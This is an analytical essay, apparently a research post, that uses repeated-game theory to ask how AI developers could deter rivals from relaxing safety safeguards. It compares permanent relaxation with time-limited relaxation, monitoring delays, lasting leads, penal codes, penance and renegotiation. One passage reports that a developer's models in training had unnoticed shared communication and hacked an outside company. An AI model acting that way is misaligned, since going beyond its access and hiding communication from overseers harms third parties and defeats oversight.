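With the payoffs used here, A and B could still cooperate below that threshold by taking turns to lapse, each earning 5 in one period and 0 in the next. The threat of permanent relaxation is enough to make each developer keep its safeguards when its turn comes, if δ is at least a quarter. Permanent relaxation would then deter A and B from lapsing out of turn, but the public would face one unsafe developer in every period. In the prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, the threshold is also one half,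 but less patient players can only defect.

The remaining argument for grim trigger is that a threat has no downside if A never has to carry it out, so A might as well make the strongest threat it can.

Wolitzky shows how much this depends on perfect observation. In his example, two partners earn 2 each per period if both work and 0 if both shirk. They see only whether the result is good or bad, not each other's effort, and a bad result sometimes occurs even when both work. Under grim trigger the first bad result ends cooperation for ever, and one will eventually occur even if neither partner shirks. As δ approaches 1, their average payoff falls towards 0, as if they had shirked from the beginning. High patience makes the permanent threat effective, but it also gives more weight to distant periods, by which time a false alarm has almost certainly ended cooperation.

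A may also have to carry out the threat when it has observed everything correctly. The example fixes t, the value of a lapse, at 5, but in practice this value will vary. At a δ of 0.9, grim trigger deters B only if a lapse earns it no more than 21 in a single period, seven times what it usually earns. A discovery that let B capture most of a new market within months might be worth more than that. B would then lapse knowing the consequences, and both developers would stay relaxed long after the opportunity had passed. A temporary response would fail to deter some smaller temptations that grim trigger does deter, but the damage from a very large one would end. The choice therefore depends partly on how often B faces temptations that only the permanent threat can deter.

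### When joint relaxation pays better

Every calculation so far has assumed that c is greater than p, so that developers earn more when all keep their safeguards than when all relax them. If c is not greater than p, B gains from the lapse and loses nothing during the response, so no δ is high enough to deter B. If p is greater than c, B also gains in every period of the response, so a longer response makes the lapse more attractive.

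Safeguards cost money, and if all developers drop them together, none loses ground to the others, so c might not exceed p. In the model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, two equally fast teams split the market in each round whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but safe teams also pay for their precautions. The same is true of the round payoffs in a 2026 experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by Fernández Domingos and Han. In models of this kind, joint safeguards can be better for developers only because unsafe development may end in disaster.

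*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which a team that ignores safety moves faster but may suffer a setback that destroys everything it has earned. When the race is short and the final prize is much larger than the earnings from each round, joint safety is better for the teams if the probability of a setback exceeds 1 minus the reciprocal of the speed advantage. If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, this threshold is one in three, because the extra speed multiplies their average payoff per round by 1.5 and a one-in-three chance of losing everything multiplies it by 2/3, which cancels the gain.

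| Probability of a setback (unsafe teams 1.5 times as fast) | Better for the teams | What spreads in the population |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.33 | All unsafe | Unsafe development |
| About 0.33 to 0.78 | All safe | Unsafe development |
| Above about 0.78 | All safe | Safe development |

A threat of joint relaxation is useful in the middle range, where the teams would be better off safe but drift into unsafe development. Below a setback probability of 0.33, the teams prefer a general relaxation, so threatening them with one doesn't deter them. These boundaries come from a model in which teams imitate successful strategies, and they aren't estimates for real developers. Han and colleagues also measure social welfare by the average benefit to the teams, so a race with a setback probability of 0.2 would fall in their "innovation zone", although people outside the companies might find a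 one-in-five chance of disaster intolerable.

Whether c exceeds p for today's developers is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for limits on the whole industry, as one would expect if they earn more under joint safeguards. But a leading company might also want such limits to hold back its challengers.

The condition has to hold for the developer that A wants to deter, and A's own payoffs don't determine whether it does. Suppose A is a well-known company with large corporate customers, and B is a newcomer. A could lose heavily from a general relaxation of safeguards, while B would earn 3.5 per period from it, compared with 3 under joint safeguards. A's threat would then give B an extra reason to lapse, because one careless release would free everybody from the safeguards that B finds most burdensome.

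Legal penalties could change this even if they were too small to prevent a lapse by themselves. Suppose a regulator fined each developer 1 for every period in which it had relaxed its safeguards. B would still earn 4 from lapsing alone, more than the 3 it earns by keeping its safeguards. But B would now earn only 2.5 from joint relaxation, instead of 3.5, so permanent relaxation would become a punishment. The threat of it would deter B if δ were at least two thirds.

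## How long a time-limited relaxation must last

At a δ of 0.9, B loses more from three periods of joint relaxation than it gains from a lapse, and two periods would also have been enough. The minimum length depends on B's patience and on how much it gains from a lapse. The phase must last considerably longer if the response is slow or if the advantage outlasts the lapse.

### The shortest phase that deters

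Suppose A notices a lapse at once, both developers relax for the next L periods, and both then reinstate their safeguards. B gains t − c in the period of the lapse. In each of the next L periods it earns p instead of c. After that it earns what it would have earned anyway, so the later periods drop out of the comparison. The phase deters B if

t − c ≤ (c − p)(δ + δ² + … + δᴸ).

The sum in the second bracket equals δ(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ). Substituting this and rearranging gives

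δᴸ ≤ 1 − (t − c)(1 − δ)/((c − p)δ).

The shortest phase is the smallest whole number L that satisfies this. If the right-hand side is zero or negative, no finite phase works. In the running example B gains 2 from a lapse, and its losses, discounted to the period of the lapse, are as follows:

| δ | Shortest phase that deters | B's loss in that phase | B's loss if relaxation is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
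| 0.9 | 2 periods | 3.42 | 18.00 |
| 0.7 | 2 periods | 2.38 | 4.67 |
| 0.6 | 3 periods | 2.35 | 3.00 |
| 0.55 | 3 periods | 2.04 | 2.44 |
| 0.51 | 5 periods | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | No finite length | – | 2.00 |

One period of relaxation is never enough here, because B loses only 2δ, which is always less than 2. In the trade example from Magazinnik's *Repeated games*, a country loses far more in each period of punishment, so one period deters any country with a δ of at least 1/3.

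The same lecture gives the condition in a form that separates the two responses. In the letters used here, it is

δ ≥ (t − c)/(t − p) + δᴸ⁺¹(c − p)/(t − p).

The first term is the threshold for grim trigger, and the second is the extra patience B needs because the phase ends. The second term shrinks quickly as L grows. In the running example, a two-period phase deters any rival with a δ of at least 0.618. That minimum falls to 0.544 for a three-period phase and 0.509 for a five-period phase. Permanent relaxation lowers it only to 0.5.

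### Patient and impatient rivals

The more patient B is, the shorter the phase needs to be. A patient B gives nearly full weight to each period of the phase, so a few periods outweigh its gain. If B is impatient, the later periods matter little to it. At a δ of 0.51, all the periods from the sixth onwards are together worth only about 0.07 to B, even if the relaxation never ends.

Grim trigger therefore adds little deterrence in the running example. For every δ above one half, some finite phase deters B, and below one half permanent relaxation fails too. The response has to be permanent only when δ is exactly one half. A doesn't know B's δ and would want a margin for error, but a five-period phase deters every rival that grim trigger deters, except those with a δ between 0.5 and 0.509.

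The payoffs can matter more than patience. As δ approaches 1, the shortest phase approaches the smallest whole number above (t − c)/(c − p), the gain from a lapse divided by the loss in each period of the phase. That ratio is 1 in the running example and much higher in two variants of it:

| Case | Gain divided by loss per period | Shortest phase at δ = 0.95 | Shortest phase at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
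| Running example | 1 | 2 periods | 2 periods |
| A lapse pays far more (t = 21) | 9 | 13 periods | 10 periods |
| Joint relaxation costs B little (p = 2.8) | 10 | 15 periods | 11 periods |

A relaxation phase whose length was chosen for an ordinary temptation will therefore fail against a much larger one. When δ is 0.9, a two-period phase deters B as long as t is no more than about 6.4. That limit rises to about 14.7 for ten periods and 21 for permanent relaxation.

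Economists who study price-fixing have examined what determines this ratio. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) analyses firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement, because each expects that undercutting the others would start a price war. In its basic model, firms sell identical products, and a firm that undercuts the others captures the whole market for one period. A firm with a small share therefore has more to gain by cheating and less to lose in the price war. If the formula is applied to this model with a δ of 0.9, a price war must last two periods to deter a firm with half the market, four periods to deter a firm with a quarter, and six to deter a firm with a fifth. Only a permanent price war deters a firm with a tenth.

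A developer that dropped its filters would not win every customer, so these figures exaggerate the difference. Deterring a small challenger probably still takes a longer phase than deterring A's largest competitor, so a phase that is long enough for the largest competitor may be too short for the challenger.

Profit growth, by contrast, shortens the phase. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if profits grow at a rate g per period, firms behave as if their discount factor were (1 + g)δ. With growth of 20 per cent per period, a δ of 0.6 is equivalent to one of 0.72, which cuts the phase from three periods to two. But growth also attracts new competitors, and a firm that expects them to erode its profits has less to lose from a price war.

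*Refundable Deposits* (2026) also finds that a short scheme can sustain cooperation, but its players put up deposits instead of threatening a punishment phase. Two or three periods are enough for most of the standard prisoner's dilemmas in the comparison. One of those games, from Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), has the same relative payoffs as the running example. The deposit must be at least as large as the gain from cheating once, however patient the players are and however long the scheme lasts. A punishment phase has the same minimum, since B must expect to lose at least 2. The result is only an analogy, though, because players hand over a deposit in advance, while a punishment phase depends on what A and B do later.

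### When the lapse goes unnoticed

A slow response weakens a temporary threat as well as a permanent one. Let m be the number of periods in which B lapses before A responds, so that m = 1 is the case considered so far. B now earns the extra t − c in each of those m periods, and the phase begins m periods after the lapse did. The condition becomes

(t − c)(1 − δᵐ) ≤ (c − p)δᵐ(1 − δᴸ).

Delay thus raises B's gain and also pushes its losses further into the future. At a δ of 0.9, the shortest phase grows much faster than the delay:

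| Periods before A responds (m) | Shortest phase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 periods |
| 2 | 3 periods |
| 3 | 5 periods |
| 4 | 8 periods |
| 5 | 12 periods |
| 6 | 21 periods |
| 7 | No length, not even permanent |

If A could cut its response time from three periods to two, it could shorten the relaxation from five periods to three. Its customers and the public would then face five periods with at least one unsafe developer instead of eight. Spending money on watching B may therefore do more good than threatening a longer relaxation.

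Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same limit for cartels. If firms can change their prices only every T periods, collusion requires a δ of at least one half to the power 1/T, which is about 0.79 when T is 3. The limit depends on how often firms can change their prices, even if they sell continuously. The United States government has used this against vaccine suppliers by buying in bulk, which made each contract worth more to a supplier that undercut the others and made the others wait longer to retaliate. A developer that releases a few very large models rather than many small updates creates a similar situation.

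Patient players can still cooperate when news of each other's actions is delayed. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, consider news that always arrives within K periods. They divide the game into K + 1 interleaved games, which they call threads. If K is 2, the first thread consists of periods 0, 3, 6 and so on, the second starts at period 1, and the third at period 2. Before each new period in a thread, everyone knows what happened in that thread's previous period. The players can therefore play each thread as if there were no delay, but with a discount factor of δᴷ⁺¹.

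With δ = 0.9 and K = 2, that factor is 0.729, high enough for a two-period phase in each thread. If B lapses in all three threads before A can respond, the phases total six relaxed periods, close to the minimum of five in the table. The threads are only a device for the proof, since no developer would run three separate safety policies in rotation, but they confirm that slow information makes players behave as if they were less patient.

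Fudenberg and colleagues also assume that each piece of news is dated. A might instead learn only that B trained a model without adequate security at some point in the past year. A would then not know how long B had benefited or whether B had already fixed the problem.

Some lapses could stay hidden for a long time. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi writes that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after its models had hacked the company Hugging Face. That was a failure of supervision, not a deliberate lapse, but if a developer can overlook such a problem in its own training for months, a rival would probably take longer to notice it. The release of a model without filters is easier to detect, because anyone with access can test the model.

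Even when a change is visible, it can take time to decide whether it counts as a lapse. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion would violate a tacit agreement not to cut prices. Developers could similarly argue about whether a new filter is "comparable" to an old one, and each period they spend arguing adds one to m.

### When the lead outlasts the lapse

The calculations so far also assume that B's advantage ends when A responds. It may not. While B is the only developer without the burden of safeguards, it may sign long contracts with customers or hire researchers away from A. Suppose this lead adds an amount a to B's earnings in the first period after the lapse, and that the addition is multiplied by a factor ρ in each later period, whether or not safeguards are in place. The lead is then worth δa/(1 − δρ) in total, and the condition becomes

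(t − c) + δa/(1 − δρ) ≤ (c − p)δ(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ).

With a δ of 0.9 and an immediate response, the shortest phases are:

| How the lead changes each period | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves (ρ = 0.5) | 3 periods | 4 periods |
| Shrinks by a fifth (ρ = 0.8) | 4 periods | 6 periods |
| Shrinks by a tenth (ρ = 0.9) | 5 periods | 10 periods |
| Never shrinks (ρ = 1) | 9 periods | No length, not even permanent |

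The main objection to short phases is that a developer that expects to profit from a lapse for years will not worry much about a response that lasts two periods. Ivaldi and colleagues make a related point about innovative markets, where a firm that expects a drastic innovation values future collusion less and has less to fear from its rivals' retaliation. The condition above includes only the extra earnings. If the lead also reduced B's loss from joint relaxation by another 1 in each relaxed period, B would lose no more than 9 even if the relaxation were permanent. A permanent lead with a = 1 brings B a total gain of 11, so B would lapse.

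If the lead is permanent, a more patient rival requires a longer phase, which reverses the earlier result, because patience makes the rival give more weight to the lead as well as to the phase. With a = 1, the shortest phase is 7 periods at a δ of 0.8, 9 at 0.9 and 71 at 0.99. If the lead instead shrinks by a fifth each period, four periods are still enough however patient B is.

The objection also applies to grim trigger. When a = 2 and the lead is permanent, the lead is worth 18 to B, exactly what B loses from permanent relaxation. B also keeps the 2 it gained in the period of the lapse, so it comes out ahead. In the example, permanent relaxation can deter B only if a permanent lead is worth no more than about 1.8 per period.

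In some cases, the objection rules out short phases but not grim trigger. If a = 1.5 and the lead is permanent, a finite phase must last 19 periods, which in a fast-moving industry would hardly differ from abandoning the safeguards for good. How often such cases arise depends on how quickly leads fade, and there is little evidence on this. Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart could mean that leads disappear quickly, or that one developer stays three months ahead for years while everyone moves at the same speed.

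B's lead might even widen each period if its model helped it build the next one faster. Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. With a = 1 and the lead growing by only 5 per cent per period, B's total gain at a δ of 0.9 would be about 18.4, slightly more than permanent relaxation can take away. Lengthening the relaxation would then no longer help, so A would have to prevent the lead or remove it.

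### Weeks, quarters and release cycles

A published commitment would have to state the length of the relaxation in weeks, months or releases. A period in the model is the time A needs to see what B has done and change its own safeguards. The formula doesn't specify how long that is, and the answer depends heavily on whether it is a week or a year.

The discount factor has to change with the period. A rival with a yearly δ of 0.9 has a monthly δ of about 0.991 and a weekly one of about 0.998. Using 0.9 for a week would mean that B gave next year's earnings less than half a per cent of the weight of this week's. With the correct factors and an immediate response, the running example gives:

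| Length of a period | δ per period | Shortest phase |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.998 | 2 weeks |
| One month | 0.991 | 2 months |
| A release cycle of four months | 0.965 | 8 months |
| One year | 0.9 | 2 years |

B is equally patient in every row. The phases differ because each row assumes a different response time. A responds to a lapse after a week in the first row and after a year in the last, and B collects extra earnings until then.

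The minimum length of the relaxation depends much less on the length of a period if A's response time is fixed in advance. Suppose A always takes three months to respond. If a period is a week, B has 13 periods before the response, and the relaxation must last at least 14 weeks. If a period is a month, the minimum is four months, and if it is a quarter, the minimum is two quarters. These minimums differ because the exact figure, about 13.4 weeks, is rounded up to whole periods. With these payoffs, the relaxation has to last only slightly longer than the lapse that A failed to answer. For a patient rival, a reasonable first estimate is the response time multiplied by the ratio of the gain to the loss per period. If B gained far more from a lapse (t = 21, a ratio of 9), three months without a response would require about 31 months of relaxation.

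Calendar time also makes the objection about leads more concrete. Suppose periods are monthly, the yearly δ is 0.9, the response comes after one month and B's lead starts at a = 1. The phase must last four months if the lead halves every three months, but 81 months, or nearly seven years, if the lead never shrinks. A promise to reinstate safeguards after seven years would reassure nobody, because the models would be obsolete long before then.

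The right unit for measuring a relaxation may differ between safeguards. Weeks make sense for a filter, which a developer can switch off within days and could switch back on almost as fast. A rule that delays release until tests are complete has an effect only when a new model is ready. If A relaxed that rule for two months and released nothing in that time, B would lose nothing. Counting in releases would solve this, but A could then prolong the relaxation by postponing the last release. A could limit this by promising to reinstate the rule after two releases or on a fixed date, whichever came first, though this would weaken deterrence somewhat if A released few models.

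### Computing the mildest punishment

When A and B can only keep or relax their safeguards, the formula gives the mildest response directly. Games with more options require a search for it. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) studies how to find the "least severe" punishment that still sustains cooperation.

Fleischmann and colleagues consider a setting that differs from a race between a few well-known developers. Many anonymous players meet in pairs, and each can leave at any time and start again with a stranger who knows nothing of its past. Without some deterrent, a cheat could exploit one partner after another and escape punishment. Each new pair therefore goes through a burdensome opening phase, called hazing, before it cooperates fully. A player that cheats loses its partner and must repeat the opening phase with the next one.

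One of their examples has three actions. Each player earns 8 per round from full cooperation, 2 from partial cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. A player that cheats on a fully cooperating partner earns 17 in that round, a gain of 9. The pair starts with one round of defection, in which each player earns 7 less than under full cooperation, and then one round of partial cooperation, in which each earns 6 less. A cheater that had to repeat this opening would lose 13, more than it gained by cheating. One round of defection alone would reduce its earnings by only 7, which is not enough to deter cheating, and two rounds would reduce them by 14, slightly more than necessary.

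For very patient players, the accumulated loss must exceed the gain from cheating at every step. With A's and B's payoffs, each round of joint relaxation loses 2 and a lapse gains 2, so the opening phase would need two rounds. This matches the two-period punishment phase for a patient rival, because a cheat faces the same losses in both settings. However, in the anonymous setting every new pair bears these losses even if nobody ever cheats, while A and B bear them only after a lapse.

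Fleischmann and colleagues prove that finding the opening phase in which players give up the least payoff is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem resembles picking whole numbers from a list, with repeats allowed, so that they add up to an exact target. For cases where the intended cooperation gives the players the highest possible total payoff, Fleischmann and colleagues have an algorithm that is practical as long as the payoffs are not very large numbers. It works only in the limit as δ approaches 1, because at a fixed δ the payoff that players must give up to deter cheating depends on when each action takes place.

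The solution with the smallest total loss can also be unfair. In another of their games, both players have the same options and earn 99 each from cooperation. The opening that loses the least gives one player 5 and the other 50 for a single round, and any equal treatment would lower their combined payoff further. Developers that can relax some safeguards and keep others face a similar choice among many partial responses, and the one that does the least damage overall may harm one of A and B more than the other.

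## How severe the response must be

Economists first studied the opposite problem, how to find the harshest punishment that players would actually carry out. Dilip Abreu took it up in the 1980s to learn how far firms could collude at any given level of patience. In passages quoted in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), he argues that this depends on how severely firms can credibly threaten anyone who breaks the agreement. For A and B, the question is whether a harsher response could deter a rival that permanent relaxation can't, or deter the same rival in less time.

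### One punishment path for each developer

A complete plan for a repeated game specifies what every player does after each of infinitely many possible histories. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that players can use a much simpler plan. A and B need only three paths, each a fixed sequence of moves for both of them: the path they mean to follow (such as joint safeguards in every period), a punishment path for A, and a punishment path for B. Whenever one developer alone departs from the path in progress, both start that developer's punishment path from its first period. If both depart at once, they carry on as if neither had. With n players, the plan has n + 1 paths. An optimal penal code is the set of punishment paths that gives each deviator the worst payoff any subgame-perfect equilibrium allows.

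The rule also applies during a punishment. If B refuses to bear a loss that its punishment requires, the punishment starts again. If A declines to hurt B when the punishment requires it, A's own punishment begins, because leniency towards a rival counts as an offence under such a code, just as a lapse does.

Debraj Ray's 2006 lecture notes, *Repeated games*, give the proof. Under mild conditions on the game, discounting guarantees that each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium. In any equilibrium where A and B keep their safeguards, B's payoff after it lapses is at least the payoff from its worst equilibrium. Replacing the original response to a lapse with B's worst equilibrium therefore makes a lapse no more attractive, so B still keeps its safeguards. The same replacement works if B deviates during the punishment. Some threat already deters B from deviating from its worst equilibrium,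 and that threat cannot be harsher than restarting the equilibrium, so restarting it is enough to deter B.

To deter B, A's response therefore need not be proportionate to the lapse. A response severe enough to stop B from releasing a model with no safeguards will also stop it from switching off one filter for a week, so A could announce the same response to both. But if B did switch off the filter, by mistake or otherwise, A would be committed to a far more damaging response than that lapse called for.

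The result also assumes that players move simultaneously within each period. *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2004) gives a two-period example in which the result fails because one player sees the other's move before choosing its own. The player that moves first can deviate in two ways. The other player can punish one of these deviations immediately, but earns 3 instead of 5 by doing so. It cannot immediately punish the other deviation. In the second period both players receive the same payoff, between 1 and 5. That payoff must be at least 3 after the deviation that can be punished immediately, or the second player would not punish it, and at most 2 after the one that cannot, or the first player would profit from it. No single response meets both requirements. A developer that can answer a rival's release within days may be in a similar position, and would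 then need different responses to different lapses.

### A stick followed by a carrot

Grim trigger already holds B to its minmax payoff, so no penal code can lower the patience threshold of one half unless the developers have another action available. Suppose they do, and each earns −2 if both take it. A developer earns at most 0 when its rival takes this action, however it responds. Assume also that a developer never earns more than 5 by taking it against a rival that keeps its safeguards, so the action offers no better way to cheat. After any lapse, both developers use this action (the stick) for one period and then return to joint safeguards (the carrot). If either refuses to use the stick, both are to use it in the next period before returning to joint safeguards.

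The plan has to satisfy two conditions. B must not want to lapse. A lapse earns it 5 − 3 = 2 more now and costs it 3 − (−2) = 5 in the next period, so the threat deters B if

5δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.4.

B must also be willing to take part in the stick. If it refuses, it gains 2 now by earning 0 instead of −2. But the stick is then imposed in the next period, so B loses 5 by earning −2 instead of 3. The condition is again 5δ ≥ 2, so one period of the stick works if δ is at least 0.4. At δ = 0.4, the punishment leaves B with a total of 0. Since that is the lowest payoff A can now hold B to, no other code would work for a less patient rival.

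Both conditions give 0.4 only because of the numbers chosen. If joint use of the stick pays −x and the best reply to it still pays 0, a lapse is unprofitable from δ = 2/(3 + x), and the developers accept the stick from δ = x/(3 + x):

| Payoff when both use the stick | Deters a lapse from | Developers accept it from | Works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
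| −4 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| −6 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A harsher punishment is a stronger deterrent, but only a patient developer will carry it out. Making the punishment longer has a similar effect. Two periods at −2 work only if δ is at least about 0.63, because the developers have to wait longer for the reward. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, firms inflict such costly punishments on themselves because failing to punish would prolong the punishment and delay the reward.

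Abreu found this pattern in markets where firms choose how much to produce. His *Extremal equilibria of oligopolistic supergames* (1986) shows that two numbers, output during the stick and output afterwards, define the harshest punishment that treats all firms alike. The firms flood the market for one period, then return to the most profitable collusion that the punishment can sustain.

Ray works through a small example of Abreu's in which two firms each choose a low, medium or high output. Each earns 10 if both choose low, earns 7 if both choose medium (the ordinary competitive result), and loses 15 if both choose high. If one firm chooses medium while the other stays low, the first earns 15 and the second earns 3. The threat of permanent competition sustains low output if the discount factor, δ, is at least 0.625. The threat of one period of high output, followed by a return to low output,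 sustains it if δ is at least 0.6. A punishment aimed only at the offender lowers the minimum to about 0.57. The offender loses 4 in the first period, then stays at low output forever, earning 3 per period while the other firm earns 15.

A more severe response only slightly reduces the patience needed to deter a lapse in both examples. It makes more difference when a patient rival faces a large temptation. At a δ of 0.9, eight periods of punishment at a payoff of −2 per period deter a lapse that earns B up to about 28.6, compared with 21 for permanent relaxation. Both developers return to their safeguards after the eight periods.

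### What the stick could be

Among AI developers, the punishment for a lapse would have to push the rival's earnings below what it gets from joint relaxation of safeguards, however the rival responds. The punishment would also have to end on schedule and be something the public could tolerate.

A joint pause in sales would reduce both developers' revenue without exposing anyone else to a new danger, but it would work as a punishment only if an outside authority imposed it on both. Otherwise, if A pauses, B can keep selling and win A's customers, so B's best reply gives it a payoff much greater than 0.

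Other possible responses would hurt the rival but are much too dangerous. A could undercut B's sales by publishing the weights of its own best model. But A could never take the weights back, and anyone could remove the model's safeguards. Sabotaging B's computers would be a crime, and B could sabotage A's in return.

A price war comes closest to the example, because if A sold access to its models below cost, B could either match the price and lose money or stop selling and earn roughly nothing. Both developers could also keep all their safeguards in place, so the punishment would fall mainly on their shareholders. A price war still has serious drawbacks. A developer with richer backers might welcome the chance to ruin a weaker competitor, competition authorities would be suspicious of firms that agreed in advance to cut prices below cost, and heavy losses could lead both developers to spend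 less on safety. OpenAI's section 4.3 provides only for a change in safeguards, so OpenAI could not announce a price war under it.

None of these actions is clearly acceptable. In the running example, an acceptable one would matter only if the rival's δ were between 0.4 and 0.5 or its temptation were exceptionally large.

### Penance

A can also punish B for a lapse without hurting itself. In penance, B restores its safeguards and keeps them for a fixed number of periods while A relaxes its own. After that, both keep their safeguards. During the penance, B earns s = 0 and A earns t = 5 in each period. If B relaxes its safeguards before the penance is over, the count of periods starts again.

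Suppose the penance lasts one period. B gains 2 from a lapse and then earns 0 instead of 3 in the next period, so the threat deters B if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. Once the penance is due, B could refuse and earn 1 instead of 0, but it would then have to do its penance a period later and earn 0 instead of 3. B therefore accepts the penance if 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3. Both conditions hold if δ ≥ 2/3, so a one-period penance works in that range.

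If the penance lasts two periods, B loses 3δ + 3δ² after a lapse, which exceeds 2 from a δ of about 0.46. But accepting is now harder. Refusing at the start earns B an extra 1 at once and costs it 3 two periods later, so it accepts only if 3δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.58. Adding a third period raises that figure again:

| Length | Penance deters a lapse from | B accepts penance from | Penance works from | Joint relaxation works from |
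|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Never |
| 2 periods | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 3 periods | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Penance is harsher on B than joint relaxation of the same length because B earns 0 per period instead of 1. Only A relaxes its safeguards during the penance. At a δ of 0.9, the shortest effective penance leaves one developer unsafe for one period after the lapse, while the shortest effective joint relaxation leaves both developers unsafe for two.

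A does not need patience to carry out its part, because relaxing its safeguards is its best reply to a rival that keeps its own. This is an advantage over the stick, which would harm A as well as B.

### Why A and B might cancel a punishment

Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out threats that one player would abandon alone, but A and B could also agree to drop a threat together. Farrell and Maskin object that if players believe they can cooperate at all, they have no reason to stop just because one of them once cheated. After a lapse, B could propose that they overlook it and return to joint safeguards. If A agrees, B keeps its gain, and if B expects A to agree, it has no reason to fear the punishment.

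The objection applies to short punishments as well as permanent ones. At a δ of 0.9, an immediate return to joint safeguards is worth 30 to each developer. The responses considered so far compare with it as follows, counting from the period after the lapse:

| Response | Worth to B | Worth to A | Would both prefer to cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent joint relaxation | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Two periods of joint relaxation | 26.2 | 26.2 | Yes |
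| One period of the stick | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| Two periods of penance | 24.3 | 33.8 | No, A would lose 3.8 |

B would like to cancel the penance, but A, the punisher, benefits more from going through with it, so penance overcomes the objection.

Farrell and Maskin turned this idea into a formal test. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point at which both would do better by switching to another part of the same plan. Two sufficiently patient players can pass the test if, for each player, there is a pair of actions that holds that player below its cooperative payoff, even with its best reply, and gives the other player at least as much as cooperation did. When B is the offender, the pair in which B keeps its safeguards and A relaxes meets both conditions, because B can earn at most 1 by refusing and A earns 5, compared with 3 each under cooperation.

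*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) showed that patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each more than its minmax payoff, even if they can renegotiate, by using punishments that always benefit the punisher. Joseph Farrell had at first conjectured that only permanent mutual defection would survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. A review of the version published in 1989 calls his conjecture "spectacularly wrong".

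The possibility of renegotiation does not raise the minimum discount factor needed for cooperation. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, report van Damme's finding that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can survive renegotiation at exactly the same discount factors at which it is subgame-perfect. In the running example, these are discount factors of one half or more. The figure of 0.58 for penance is higher only because a penance of fixed length has to last a whole number of periods. At a δ of one half, B could do one period of penance and then, with a probability of two-thirds set by public lottery, do another. That leaves B with exactly its minmax payoff, as permanent relaxation does, and A still gains from the punishment.

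Other games are less favourable to cooperation. In Farrell and Maskin's model of two firms that compete on price, full collusion survives renegotiation only if each firm gets almost a third of the profits. If the firms choose quantities instead, each needs more than a ninth. In a modified game of stone, paper, scissors, no cooperation survives at all. Developers' real payoffs could cause a similar problem. If A's customers chose it for its reputation for safety, so that A would earn less than 3 by relaxing alone, A would gain nothing from B's penance, and both developers would want to call it off.

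Some theorists doubt that the chance to talk so easily undermines punishments that also hurt the punisher. In work by Asheim that Farrell and Maskin describe, a player that agrees to cancel a punishment risks that the other is only pretending to agree, and will cheat and then insist on returning to the original plan. Since neither player had carried out that plan, the rule about simultaneous departures applies and the cheat goes unpunished. Fear of this might lead A to refuse B's proposal to cancel, even if the punishment was costing A money. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* likewise concludes that outcomes proof against renegotiation always exist. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how far A would trust B after a lapse. A mutual punishment would be a weak threat if A trusted B enough to cancel it.

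### Who restores safeguards first

The main weakness of penance is that the developer that has just lapsed, B, must restore its safeguards first, while its rival, A, operates without any. B has to believe that A, which it has just wronged, will restore its own safeguards when the penance ends. If A never does, B will have kept its safeguards for one further period in vain before both stay relaxed for ever. With a δ of 0.9, B still prefers two periods of penance to permanent relaxation if it sees at least a 16 per cent chance that A will keep its word. With a δ of 0.6, it needs to be about 91 per cent sure. A more patient developer will accept a larger risk because it places more value on the future benefits of joint safeguards.

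Some lapses also leave B unable to do penance. If B has published a model's weights, customers who want an unfiltered model can use the copies, so A gains little when B later becomes more careful.

OpenAI could not use penance under its current clause. Section 4.3 requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and during penance the rival's would be more protective. The requirement makes sense for a company that wants to limit total risk, but it also prevents OpenAI from receiving the compensation for the lapse that would make the punishment renegotiation-proof.

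The reward gives A a motive to accuse B of lapses that never happened, because A gains 3.8 at a δ of 0.9 if B wrongly accepts two periods of penance. B would therefore have good reason to insist that someone other than A decide whether a lapse has occurred.

Penance is harder to arrange with more than two developers. If B were one of five developers and lapsed, it would keep its safeguards while the other four relaxed, leaving four developers unsafe instead of one. Each of the four would also face three relaxed competitors, so it would earn less than if it alone had relaxed, and perhaps less than under joint safeguards. Farrell and Maskin say their results extend to larger groups, but they doubt their test is the right one there because some players could make a separate deal.

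A payment from B to A could replace the penance and leave everyone's safeguards in place. At a δ of 0.9, B would pay up to 5.7 to escape a two-period penance, and A would accept anything above 3.8. Even the lowest payment would cost B about 3.4 when discounted to the period of the lapse, more than the 2 it gained. But A would waive a one-period penance for as little as 2, which discounts to 1.8, so B could lapse, pay and still come out slightly ahead. If payments are possible, A should therefore threaten a two-period penance, although one period would be enough to deter B if it couldn't pay to avoid it.

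## False alarms and the cost of long phases

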